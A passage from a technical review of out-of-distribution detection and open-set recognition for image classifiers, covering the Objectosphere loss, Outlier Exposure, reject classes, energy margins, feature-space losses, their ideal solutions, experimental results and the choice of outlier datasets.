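$$J_O(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max\big(\xi - \|F(x)\|,\,0\big)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to a known class} \\[4pt] \|F(x)\|^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a training outlier} \end{cases}$$

Here $\xi$ is the smallest magnitude that a known input can have without a penalty, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term.

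If $\xi = 50$, a digit with a feature magnitude of 30 is 20 short, so it adds a penalty of $\lambda \times 20^2 = 400\lambda$ to the loss, and training lengthens its vector. A digit with a magnitude of 50 or more adds no penalty. A letter used as a training outlier, with a magnitude of 5, adds $\lambda \times 5^2 = 25\lambda$, and training shortens its vector. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the two penalties are 4 and 0.25. For comparison, the cross-entropy of a digit classifier that guesses uniformly is $\ln 10$, about 2.3.

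By Theorem 2, the Objectosphere loss on an outlier has a single minimum, at $F = 0$, when the last layer has no biases. The entropic part is at least $\log K$ and the magnitude part is at least zero. Both reach these lower bounds at the origin, and the magnitude part is positive everywhere else. With unequal biases, the two parts would be smallest at different points, because a zero feature vector would no longer give equal probabilities.

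Both theorems describe the best feature vector for a single outlier, as if training could move that vector freely. They do not show that training reaches the optimum for all outliers at once, since the same weights must also classify inputs from the known classes. They also do not cover inputs outside the training set.

The Objectosphere loss pulls outliers to the origin and pushes known inputs outside a sphere of radius $\xi$. It doesn't use class prototypes, which are reference points for each class that the network would compare an input to. The magnitude term ignores direction, so cross-entropy has to separate the known classes from one another.

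Dhamija and colleagues present this as an advantage over a reject class, which requires the features of all outliers to lie in one region, however different the outliers are. The origin is also a single place, but without biases it touches the region of every known class. The feature vector of a letter B can therefore still point towards the digit 8, as long as it is short. The network might also need less capacity to learn features specific to letters, though Dhamija and colleagues only suggest this and do not test it.

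### Scores and settings

An Objectosphere network can use the MSP as its confidence score. Since training has separated the magnitudes as well, Dhamija and colleagues also multiply the two:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_c p_c(x)\cdot\|F(x)\|$$

If a known input and an unknown one both have an MSP of 0.95 but feature magnitudes of 60 and 12, their scaled scores are 57 and 11.4, and a threshold can separate them. The scaled score is no longer a probability, so the threshold has to be set for each network's feature scale.

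The method has two settings, $\xi$ and $\lambda$. A larger $\xi$ tends to lengthen all feature vectors, including those of unknown inputs, and can affect the learning rate, so it does not necessarily separate known from unknown inputs better. Dhamija and colleagues recommend choosing the settings by cross-class validation. If the outliers are letters, this means training on half of the letters, measuring how well the network rejects the other half, and repeating the process for different settings. Held-out letters imitate unknown inputs better than new images of the training letters would. But the test covers only letters, and it requires extra training runs.

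The 2018 paper does not state the weight or the value of $\xi$ it used. Dhamija and colleagues put their training parameters in the default settings of their published code, which covers only the MNIST experiments. Van den Bergh and colleagues had to search for their own values, so they tried three weights and three values of $\xi$ on validation data. A lower $\xi$ did best in their harder tests.

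Values from different implementations are not interchangeable, because several versions of the loss are in circulation:

- Van den Bergh and colleagues write the penalty for known inputs as $\max(0, \xi - \|F\|^2)$. With $\xi = 50$, that penalty vanishes once the magnitude exceeds about 7.1, so the digit with a magnitude of 30 would pay nothing.
- PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.objectosphere* follows the original loss, with a default $\xi$ of 1. That would hardly affect known inputs in a network like LeNet++, where magnitudes average in the tens. Its score multiplies the MSP by the length of the *logit* vector, not the feature vector.
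- Ludwig applies the penalty to the logits as well. Zero logits always give equal probabilities, so this version does not need a last layer without biases, but it also leaves the features free to be long.

### The 2018 experiments

In the first experiment, LeNet++ learned to classify MNIST digits, with handwritten letters from the NIST collection as training outliers. Both new losses changed the features greatly:

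| Training | Magnitude, digits | Magnitude, unknown inputs | Entropy, unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 94.9 | 32.3 | 0.32 |
| Entropic Open-Set | 50.1 | 1.5 | 1.98 |
| Objectosphere | 76.8 | 2.2 | 2.03 |

The entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities, and its maximum for ten classes is 2.30. Most of the change came from the entropic loss alone. It produced shorter vectors for unknown inputs than the Objectosphere loss did, as one might expect in a two-dimensional feature space, where the other minima are normally absent. The magnitude penalty mainly lengthened the vectors for the digits.

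In the second experiment, Dhamija and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-18 with 1,024 features, to classify CIFAR-10. They split the superclasses (groups of related classes) of CIFAR-100 into two halves, using one for training outliers and the other for unknown inputs. They also tested the network on images of house numbers from SVHN.

The next table gives the share of known inputs that each network classified correctly at a threshold that accepted one unknown input in a thousand:

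| Known classes and unknown inputs | Ordinary softmax | Reject class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere | Objectosphere, scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST; Devanagari characters | 0% | 44.0% | 87.5% | 91.1% | – |
| MNIST; NotMNIST (printed letters) | 34.0% | 71.8% | 85.8% | 89.7% | – |
| MNIST; CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.2% | 95.5% | 97.9% | 97.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10; unseen half of CIFAR-100 | 7.1% | 16.0% | 17.8% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
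| CIFAR-10; house numbers | 29.5% | 30.2% | 23.4% | 33.9% | 39.0% |

The Devanagari result is the most impressive. With a reject class trained on the same letters, the network kept fewer than half of the digits. With the entropic loss it kept 87.5%, so most of the improvement over the reject class came without the magnitude penalty. At a looser threshold that accepted one Devanagari character in ten, the four methods were much closer, keeping between 90% and 98% of the digits.

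NotMNIST is a weaker test of unfamiliar classes because it consists of letters in various fonts, and the training outliers were handwritten letters.

Results on colour photographs were much poorer. Even the best method kept only about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images when the unknown inputs came from the unseen half of CIFAR-100. On house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than ordinary training, at 23.4% against 29.5%, and it was behind at all four thresholds in the paper. The same penalty had helped greatly on Devanagari, and Hendrycks and colleagues used it successfully with CIFAR-10 and a far larger collection of web pictures. Dhamija and colleagues found that the choice of outliers mattered for the digit classifier, since letters worked but CIFAR images did not.

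The Objectosphere loss reversed the deterioration on house numbers, and the scaled score improved the result further. The scaled score did not help on LeNet++, so the table has no values for it there. This difference fits the theory, because a network with 1,024 features has far more room for long vectors with uniform probabilities than a network with two. However, the paper reports magnitudes only for LeNet++, so it does not show that such vectors caused the entropic loss's poor result on house numbers.

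Small differences in the table mean little. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, about ten of the 10,032 Devanagari characters pass, and four of the 4,500 CIFAR-100 images do. A few unusual images can therefore change the threshold, and so the share of known inputs that pass.

The table also gives only one value per method and no spread across training runs. Dhamija and colleagues acknowledge that with some random initial weights, the entropic loss matched or beat the Objectosphere loss on LeNet++. The gap of 3.6 points on Devanagari might disappear if training were repeated, but the gap of more than 40 points between either loss and the reject class is much less likely to be due to chance.

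Later measurements by van den Bergh and colleagues indicate how widely results can vary. They trained networks on four CIFAR-10 classes, with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and ten others as unknown inputs, and repeated this five times with new classes each time. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the Objectosphere networks classified 65.5% of known inputs correctly, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points. Networks trained with Outlier Exposure reached 57.4%, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. Part of this variation comes from changing the classes, but the eight-point advantage is small compared with it. At a rate of one in ten, the two methods were practically equal, at 93.2% and 92.9%.

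### Side effects of the pull towards the origin

The loss also pulls known inputs that look like outliers towards the origin. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this *magnitude collapse*. To demonstrate it, they trained networks on handwritten digits, with the letters a to m as outliers. These included i and l, which can be indistinguishable from a 1. For the same vertical stroke, the loss pushes the feature vector to be long when the label is "1" and to have zero length when it is "l".

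They then set a threshold on validation data and measured the share of test digits in each class that the system both accepted and labelled correctly. With the Objectosphere loss, this share was between 58.1% and 88.7% for the digit 1, depending on which of five scoring methods they used. It was at least 97.7% for every other digit except 9, which resembles a g. The ordinary network scored between 94.1% and 97.6% on the 1s. Outlier Exposure also scored low on them, at 65.7% to 86.6%, so the explicit magnitude penalty is not the only cause. With a reject class, the share for the digit 1 fell to 67.0% under the least suitable scoring method. Van den Bergh and colleagues also found that magnitudes collapsed on ImageNet when known classes and outliers were similar.

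*Suppressing the Extraction of Features from Unknown Samples* (Bösch, 2023), a bachelor thesis that Günther supervised, points out that a network can produce a feature vector of length zero even if its earlier layers respond strongly to an outlier. For example, if two detectors both output 5 and the next layer weights them by +1 and −1, the sum is zero. The network may have learned that these two responses occur together in the training outliers. A new kind of input that activates only one of the detectors would then produce a feature of 5 or −5.

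To prevent this cancellation, Bösch removed the final feature layer and restricted the remaining features and their weights to positive values. Some of the modified networks suppressed their responses to unknown inputs, but those with lower magnitudes did not achieve better open-set results, so shortening the feature vectors further is not enough to improve rejection.

The pull towards the origin has another drawback for systems meant to learn new classes over time. Such a system has to sort the inputs it rejects as unknown into groups that might become classes. *Moving Towards Open Set Incremental Learning* (2019) notes that this is difficult if training has compressed all unknown classes into the same small region.

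### Later uses

Raman spectroscopy identifies a substance from the way it scatters laser light. A laboratory cannot collect spectra of every substance it might encounter, so a classifier will be given unknown ones. In *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021), Balytskyi, Bendesky and colleagues trained a network on 20 amino acids, with ten other chemicals as outliers, and tested it on ten more chemicals absent from the training data.

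With ordinary softmax and a confidence threshold of 0.99, the network still identified 10.0% of the spectra from unseen chemicals as amino acids and left 7.0% of the amino acid spectra undecided. With the entropic loss and a threshold of 0.93, it misidentified none of the unseen chemicals as amino acids and left 2.37% of the amino acid spectra undecided. The Objectosphere loss, with a threshold of 0.91, reduced the undecided share to 0.26%, again with no false positives.

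These conditions were favourable. Balytskyi and colleagues scanned each substance as a grid of points, then trained on five sixths of the spectra and tested on the rest, so the test spectra apparently came from the same samples as the training spectra. The thresholds also seem to be the ones that happened to exclude all the unseen chemicals, and a laboratory could not find such a threshold without samples of the substances it does not expect. Balytskyi and colleagues write the penalty for known inputs in terms of the squared magnitude, as van den Bergh and colleagues do.

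A later study of bacteria, *Enhancing Open-World Bacterial Raman Spectra Identification by Feature Regularization* (2023), found that both losses significantly improved the handling of unknown classes. It combined them with classifiers that each separate one class from the rest, to give more definite answers on known bacteria without allowing errors or false positives.

Face recognition has a similar problem, because a system with a few enrolled people must also process images of many strangers. *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) trained a small additional network on features from existing face-recognition models. On surveillance images from the UCCS dataset, the original feature magnitudes for enrolled people and strangers overlapped considerably. The Objectosphere loss reduced this overlap, while ordinary softmax training did not.

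Some larger systems also include the loss. *A Novel Decomposed Feature-Oriented Framework for Open-Set Semantic Segmentation on LiDAR Data* (2025) uses it as one of five losses, to help separate known from unknown objects in laser scans. Two of the other losses, a contrastive loss and a center loss, group the features of each class more tightly, which the magnitude penalty does not do.

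## Do the different outlier losses learn different things?

A network can learn to give outliers equal class probabilities (the uniform target), but it can also learn other responses. A reject class gives outliers their own label, energy margins lower the overall level of their logits, and some recent losses turn their feature vectors away from those of the known classes. Papers that propose these alternatives usually report better detection than Outlier Exposure. Working out what the uniform target makes a network estimate helps us judge whether the alternatives teach it something different.

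### What the uniform target estimates

Suppose a network could give every input $x$ exactly the output that minimizes the average loss. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities at $x$, meaning how common such inputs are among in-distribution data and among training outliers. Let $p(y|x)$ be the true probability of class $y$ if $x$ is in-distribution, and $f_y(x)$ the probability that the network outputs for that class. The input $x$ then contributes this much to the average loss:

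$$-p_{\text{in}}(x)\sum_{y=1}^{K} p(y|x)\log f_y(x)\;-\;\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\sum_{y=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log f_y(x)$$

Both sums contain $\log f_y(x)$, so they combine into one, with the weight $p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y|x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K$ for class $y$. Since the outputs must add up to 1, the sum is smallest when they are proportional to these weights:

$$f_y(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y|x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

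Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove the same result and split it into two familiar quantities. With $r(x) = p_{\text{in}}(x)/[p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)]$, the optimum becomes

$$f_y(x) = r(x)\,p(y|x) + \frac{1-r(x)}{K}$$

The first quantity, $r(x)$, is the probability that $x$ is in-distribution if there are $\lambda$ outliers for every in-distribution input. An ideal discriminator, a network that only tells the two groups apart, would output $r(x)$. An ordinary classifier estimates the second quantity, $p(y|x)$. After Outlier Exposure, the MSP combines the two in one number.

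Suppose there are ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$, and an input's most likely class has a true probability of 0.99. The ideal MSP is 0.99 if no training outliers resemble that input. It falls to (0.99 + 0.05)/1.5, or about 0.69, if such inputs are equally common among the known inputs and the outliers, and to (0.99 + 0.45)/5.5, or about 0.26, if they are nine times as common among the outliers. The Entropic Open-Set loss has the same kind of optimum, with the ratio of outliers to known inputs in place of $\lambda$.

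An input can also get a low MSP because its class is unclear. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin. The coin has a national design on one side and a design shared by all countries on the other. If the training outliers are poker chips, the ideal network gives every country the same probability for a chip, because $r(x) = 0$. It does the same for the shared side of a coin, because $p(y|x)$ is $1/K$ for every country, whatever the value of $r(x)$. Neither MSP nor $H(U;p)$ can therefore separate the coin from the chip, since both are computed from these probabilities.

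Less extreme cases also mix the two reasons. A handwritten digit that could equally be a 4 or a 9 has an ideal MSP of 0.5 where there are no outliers. An unmistakable digit has the same ideal MSP where outliers are about two and a half times as common as digits. This matters only if the system should respond differently to the two kinds of uncertain input, for example by turning over an ambiguous coin but rejecting a poker chip.

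### Reject classes and energy margins

A reject class keeps the two quantities apart. Its loss is ordinary cross-entropy with $K+1$ outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[-\log f_{K+1}(x')\big]$$

By the same reasoning as before, the optimum is $f_{K+1}(x) = 1-r(x)$ for the reject class and $f_y(x) = r(x)\,p(y|x)$ for each known class. A detector can therefore score an input by $1-f_{K+1}$, which is $r(x)$ alone, or by the largest probability among the known classes, which also takes the classifier into account. For ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the ideal scores are:

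| Input | Uniform target: MSP | Reject class: $1-f_{K+1}$ | Reject class: largest known-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear class, no outliers nearby | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Clear class, outliers equally common | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Clear class, outliers nine times as common | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| All ten classes equally likely, no outliers nearby | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Found only among outliers | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

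Both reject-class scores separate the last two rows, the common side of the coin and the poker chip. Dividing the reject probability equally among the known classes would turn the last column into the first. The outputs of an ideal Outlier Exposure network can therefore be computed from those of an ideal reject-class network, but not the reverse.

Energy margins look quite different. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

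$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{l_c(x)}$$

The energy is low when at least one logit is high. Unlike softmax probabilities, it depends on the overall level of the logits. In one example from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The energy can therefore serve as an outlier score without outlier training.

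To widen the gap, Liu and colleagues fine-tune the network with cross-entropy plus a weighted energy loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

The first term lowers the energy of known inputs to $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second raises that of outliers to $m_{\text{out}}$. Both are squared penalties, like the one Objectosphere puts on short feature vectors of known inputs. With margins of −23 and −5, a known input with an energy of −20 adds 9 to the loss, and an outlier with an energy of −11 adds 36. The method needs suitable values for the two margins as well as outliers. The margins seem to be swapped in the search ranges that Liu and colleagues list, since the formula only makes sense if $m_{\text{in}}$ is the lower one.

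Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the class probabilities, so an ideal network can minimize both parts of the loss at once. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that its class probabilities are then those of an ordinary classifier, and its energy is

$$E(x) = r(x)\,m_{\text{in}} + \big(1-r(x)\big)\,m_{\text{out}}$$

Here $r(x)$ gives both groups equal weight. If an input is equally common in both, its ideal energy is halfway between the margins, at −14 in the example. The ideal energy depends only on $r(x)$, so it ranks inputs exactly as an ideal discriminator would.

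FPR95 here always means the share of unknown inputs accepted. In their own tests with CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues reduced it from 8.5% with Outlier Exposure to 3.3% with their method. With CIFAR-100, it fell by 10.6 percentage points.

Later comparisons show no consistent advantage. In *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained both methods for longer because the original settings worked much worse. Energy margins were slightly ahead with CIFAR-10, at 3.0% against 3.4%, but behind with CIFAR-100, at 42.3% against 37.8%. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, energy margins were about five points behind with ImageNet-1K. Which method does better seems to depend more on the training settings than on the loss.

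### The same two quantities on CIFAR

To see how much the loss matters, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared several methods using the same type of network. The training outliers were about nine million photographs from OpenImages, shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. Besides Outlier Exposure and a reject class, they trained a joint network in which $K$ outputs classify known inputs and one further output estimates $r(x)$. The two parts have separate losses but share all layers except the last. They also trained a separate discriminator network.

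The table gives the FPR95. The averages cover seven sets of unknown inputs for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10: average | CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 pictures | CIFAR-100: average | CIFAR-100: CIFAR-10 pictures | CIFAR-100: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, MSP | 53.0% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 80.6% | 75.5% |
| Outlier Exposure, MSP | 15.2% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 84.6% | 47.4% |
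| Reject class, $1-f_{K+1}$ | 18.8% | 72.0% | 31.1% | 93.9% | 11.6% |
| Reject class, largest known-class probability | 16.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 84.5% | 37.1% |
| Joint network, discriminator only | 19.6% | 77.5% | 31.9% | 95.3% | 10.8% |
| Joint network, discriminator times classifier | 16.0% | 58.8% | 33.0% | 82.7% | 37.3% |
| Separate discriminator | 23.5% | 83.8% | 32.5% | 96.5% | 14.3% |

The methods perform similarly on average. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested them with other outliers and with a set of animal classes from ImageNet. Across all five combinations of known classes and outliers, the mean FPR95 was 19.5% for Outlier Exposure, between 19.3% and 19.6% for a reject class, and 18.4% for the joint network with both parts combined, compared with 60.8% for the ordinary network.

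These averages make every method that trains on outliers look better than it is, because they include synthetic noise and a small set of classroom pictures that nearly all of these methods reject almost perfectly. Averaging also hides that scores estimating only $r(x)$ are much better than the others at rejecting house numbers but worse at rejecting pictures from the other CIFAR dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the joint network's discriminator had an AUROC of 48% on CIFAR-10 pictures, no better than guessing, while MSP on an ordinary network reached 76%.

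This is probably because both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images. A discriminator trained to tell CIFAR-100 from OpenImages can use differences between Tiny Images and OpenImages, and judged by those differences, a CIFAR-10 image looks like a known one. When the outliers also came from Tiny Images, the discriminator's AUROC rose to 77%. Differences between collections don't help the classifier tell the known classes apart, because those classes all come from one collection. The classifier can therefore help with near unknowns that the discriminator misses.

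For this reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a score that uses both parts when the unknown inputs are unpredictable. They choose the largest known-class probability of a reject-class network, or its counterpart in the joint network. Unlike Outlier Exposure, both kinds of network can separate ambiguous known inputs from outliers. The joint network's discriminator can also learn from in-distribution pictures without labels. With labels for only 10% of the in-distribution pictures, the joint network did better than Outlier Exposure.

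The comparison also shows that the two tasks can help each other. With CIFAR-10, the discriminator had an FPR95 of 19.6% when it shared its layers with the classifier and 23.5% when it did not. The classifier's MSP got better at detecting outliers too, even though its own outputs were never trained to respond to them. Using MSP, the classifier accepted 29.3% of unknown inputs, compared with 53.0% for an ordinary network. But with CIFAR-100, its MSP hardly improved.

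### Softened labels

The softened labels of Wan and colleagues keep the $K$ outputs of an ordinary classifier but replace the uniform target. Their method, AOE, divides the logits by a temperature $T$ between 1 and 10, which the network learns along with its weights. The loss on an outlier is

$$D\big(\text{softmax}(l/T),\,U\big) + D\big(\text{softmax}(l),\,\text{softmax}(l/T)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term makes the softened output more uniform, and the second moves the network's actual output towards the softened one. With $T = 4$, the softened version of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 is 0.51, 0.27 and 0.22. The order of the classes survives, so the target still contains the information that the outlier resembles the first class most. The method needs no data beyond the usual outliers, and the detector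 does not use the temperature.

For an input found only among the outliers, the ideal output is still uniform. Softening with a temperature above 1 makes any uneven output more even, so only the uniform output equals its own softened version. Softened labels change how training approaches the uniform output, and they can change the optimum for inputs that occur among both inliers and outliers.

In a control experiment, Wan and colleagues gave the outliers random labels instead of softened ones. Random labels that favour no class average out to the uniform target, so the expected loss is the same as in Outlier Exposure. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, AOE had lowered the FPR95 on far unknowns from 54.8% to 46.1%. A random class for each outlier gave 51.2%, and random soft labels gave 50.2%. The standard deviations were between two and four points.

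About half of the improvement appeared with random soft labels, which carry no information about the classes an outlier resembles. That half may come from chance or from the noise that random labels add to training. On near unknowns with CIFAR-10, random soft labels account for only about a quarter of the improvement.

### Losses on the feature vector

Other losses act on the features. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) introduced the reciprocal point, the opposite of a class prototype. In a classifier of cats and dogs, the cat's reciprocal point would represent everything that is not a cat. Known inputs should lie far from their own class's reciprocal point. *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2021) adds a margin that limits the space left open to unknown inputs. It also generates confusing training examples from the known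 data and the reciprocal points, so it needs no collection of outliers. Both papers report better results than earlier open-set classifiers on all their datasets, but these results cannot show how reciprocal points would compare with Outlier Exposure given the same outliers.

Wu and colleagues do use collected outliers. They start from neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The feature vectors of each known class gather around a single direction, that of the class's weight vector $w_c$ in the last layer. The known inputs then occupy at most $K$ dimensions of the feature space, and the remaining dimensions are free for outliers. The separation loss measures how far an outlier's features are from being at right angles to all the class weights:

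$$L_{\text{sep}}(x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left|\frac{F(x')\cdot w_c}{\|F(x')\|\,\|w_c\|}\right|$$

In the earlier example with two classes, the weight vectors are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The feature vectors $(30,30,0)$ and $(0,0,40)$ both give the classes equal probabilities, so they have the same loss under the uniform target. The separation loss is 0.71 for the first and 0 for the second. Because it ignores length, it doesn't penalize the second vector, which Objectosphere would shorten to zero.

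Wu and colleagues add this loss to Outlier Exposure, along with a clustering term that turns each known input's features towards the weight vector of its class. Together, the two terms lowered the FPR95 from 3.4% to 2.5% with CIFAR-10, from 37.8% to 29.5% with CIFAR-100 and from 59.7% to 56.7% with ImageNet-1K. With CIFAR-100, the separation loss alone gave about half of the improvement, while the clustering term alone made detection slightly worse. Pushing outliers away from the class weights by ordinary distance instead of angle raised the FPR95 to 43.2%, which is worse than Outlier Exposure alone.

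The method works best when there are more features than classes. With only 64 features for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the improvement shrank to about two points. The method also relies on neural collapse, which may not occur if some classes are much more common than others.

Wu and colleagues describe their method as the first to use outliers to separate features, though Objectosphere already separated them by length. Their own measurements show that Outlier Exposure changes the features too. They measured how much of each feature vector lies outside the space spanned by the class weights. The gap between known and unknown inputs was 0.13 in an ordinary network, 0.42 after Outlier Exposure and 0.43 with the new losses, so the new losses added almost nothing by this measure. They had a larger effect on the angle between the features and the weight vector of the predicted class. The gap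 in its cosine was 0.22 in the ordinary network, 0.47 after Outlier Exposure and 0.75 with the new losses.

RecOE, the method in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, learns where outliers lie instead of deriving it from the class weights. It fits one subspace to the features of known inputs and another to those of outliers. The features are first scaled to length 1 and centred on the average of the group in question. If the columns of $U_j$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace of group $j$, the reconstruction error is the squared length of what the subspace cannot represent:

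$$E_j(x) = \big\|\hat z_j - U_j U_j^{\top}\hat z_j\big\|^2, \qquad j \in \{\text{in},\text{out}\}$$

The score is $E_{\text{out}}(x) - E_{\text{in}}(x)$, which is high for known inputs. Suppose the features have three dimensions, the known inputs' subspace is the first axis and the outliers' subspace is the second. A centred vector of $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ has $E_{\text{in}} = 0.36$ and $E_{\text{out}} = 0.64$, so its score is 0.28.

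During training, RecOE adds three terms to cross-entropy. The first reduces each input's error in the subspace of its own group. The second adds a penalty of $\max(0,\,m-E_j(x))$ when the input's error in the other group's subspace is below a margin $m$. The third discourages overlap between the subspaces. For ImageNet-1K the margin is 5, but the error of the scaled and centred features is never more than 4, so the second term always pushes the groups apart. Besides the outliers, the method needs two small matrices, which add less than 1% to the number of trained parameters on CIFAR-10, and each epoch takes about 18% longer.

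The reported gains over Outlier Exposure are large. FPR95 fell from 13.8% to 4.4% with CIFAR-10 and from 61.9% to 36.3% with ImageNet-1K. The method of Wu and colleagues scored 9.0% and 60.2% in the same tests. About four fifths of the CIFAR-10 improvement came from one test set, the Places365 scenes, while Outlier Exposure already rejected almost everything in three of the other four. Results were mixed when known classes and outliers came from the same collection.

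Two further experiments suggest that much of RecOE's advantage on ImageNet-1K comes from how it scores the features. A version with only the subspace for known inputs had an FPR95 of 38.2%, which is within the variation between runs of the full method. Another version trained only the two subspaces and kept the network fixed, so the outliers did not change the network's features. Its FPR95 was 46.8%, still far better than Outlier Exposure's. Mahalanobis++, which measures distances between features and uses no outliers, came close with 49.5%. RecOE and Outlier Exposure differ in both training and score, so Outlier Exposure might narrow the gap with a score based on features.

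### Inputs that resemble neither group

All the ideal solutions compare in-distribution data with one particular choice of outliers. An input's contribution to the average loss is proportional to its densities in the two groups, so where both densities are close to zero, the loss barely constrains the classifier's output.

Even where the ideal answer exists, it may not be the one the user wants. Suppose a classifier of everyday objects receives an X-ray whose density is $10^{-9}$ among the known inputs and $10^{-12}$ among the outliers. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $r(x)$ is then 0.9995, and an ideal discriminator would accept the X-ray as known. The X-ray is more likely to be a known input than a training outlier, but the user wanted to know whether it was unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* raises a related objection to detectors in general.

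Density models are a special case of the same comparison. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ranking inputs by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal discriminator whose outliers are uniform noise, since uniform noise has the same density everywhere. They trained such a discriminator with CIFAR-10 as the known data. It detected noise perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other kinds of unknown input was 46%. Learning to recognize noise teaches a network little about unfamiliar photographs, which offers another reason why density models detect them so poorly.

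More realistic narrow outliers have a similar effect. With house numbers as the outliers for CIFAR-10, the joint network's discriminator reached an AUROC of 100% on other house numbers but averaged only 58% on seven other sets. Combining it with the classifier raised that average to 90%, compared with about 85% for MSP on an ordinary network. The classifier helps because it has learned features of the known classes that don't depend on the outliers.

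How the network treats inputs unlike either group therefore depends on the features it has learned. If a new kind of input produces features similar to those of the training outliers, the network will treat it like them. But the features that best separate the two training sets may be useless for detecting new kinds of unknown input. When Bitterwolf and colleagues shrank the outliers with a different resizing method from the one used for the known pictures, their discriminator separated the training data perfectly and its loss fell almost to zero. It had learned to recognize traces of the resizing, and it failed to detect new kinds of unknown input.

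Real networks also differ from the ideal solution on inputs that do resemble the training data. The formulas allow a separate output for every input, but a network produces all its outputs with the same weights, learned from a limited number of examples and training steps. Methods with the same ideal ranking can therefore give very different results. For example, a density model and a discriminator trained against noise rank inputs identically in theory, but with CIFAR-10 as the known data, their AUROCs on house numbers were 7% and 71%.

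The limits of a real network may also explain why the entropic loss did much better than a reject class in the Devanagari test of Dhamija and colleagues. A reject class groups very different outliers together. This would not matter in the ideal solution, where the output for each input is independent of the others, but it may matter in a real network.

Another difference arises because each training picture usually has only one label. The ideal classifier gives every country the same probability for the common side of a coin. But a network that has memorized its training photographs can predict the labeled country for each one, perhaps from a scratch or the background. Its confidence on new photographs of that side then depends on which of these incidental details they share. Neural collapse can cause the same problem because it moves ambiguous training inputs as close to their class's weight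 vector as clear ones.

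## What makes a set of training outliers work?

Training on outliers teaches a network to separate its known classes from one set of other inputs. Whether this helps with other outliers depends on the set. Between them, the two 2018 papers proposed that it helps if the set is large, varied, realistic, and close to the known classes. The evidence is much better for some of these properties than for others.

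### The collections in use

Most of the results below come from a handful of collections:

- 80 Million Tiny Images consists of web pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, the same size as those in CIFAR. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR.
- 300K Random Images is a sample of 300,000 of these pictures. Its cleaning went further. According to the supplement to *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, it leaves out everything that belongs to the classes of CIFAR or of the scene datasets Places and LSUN.
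- ImageNet-22K has about 14 million photographs, from which users normally remove the classes of ImageNet-1K.
- TIN-597 is the outlier set that *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* used for a CIFAR-10 network, following the OpenOOD benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. As the name suggests, it has 597 classes of pictures in the style of Tiny ImageNet.
- YFCC-15M has 15 million photographs from the website Flickr.
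- WikiText-2 has about two million words. For their text classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues filtered out sentences of low quality.

The largest of these, 80 Million Tiny Images, was withdrawn by its creators in 2020 because of its offensive content. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) still used it to keep results comparable with earlier work. The 300K sample is still available through the Outlier Exposure code repository. Liznerski and colleagues also warn that outlier images can bias a detector towards flagging particular kinds of subject, which is a reason to prefer a set small enough to inspect.

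Even after copies of the CIFAR images are removed, the outliers still include some other pictures of dogs and trucks. These train the network to be uncertain about images it should classify confidently, but they do little harm in a varied collection. If pictures like a given dog are a hundredth as common among the outliers as among the known inputs, then with ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the formula for the ideal network lowers the MSP only from 0.99 to 0.986.

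### The number of outliers

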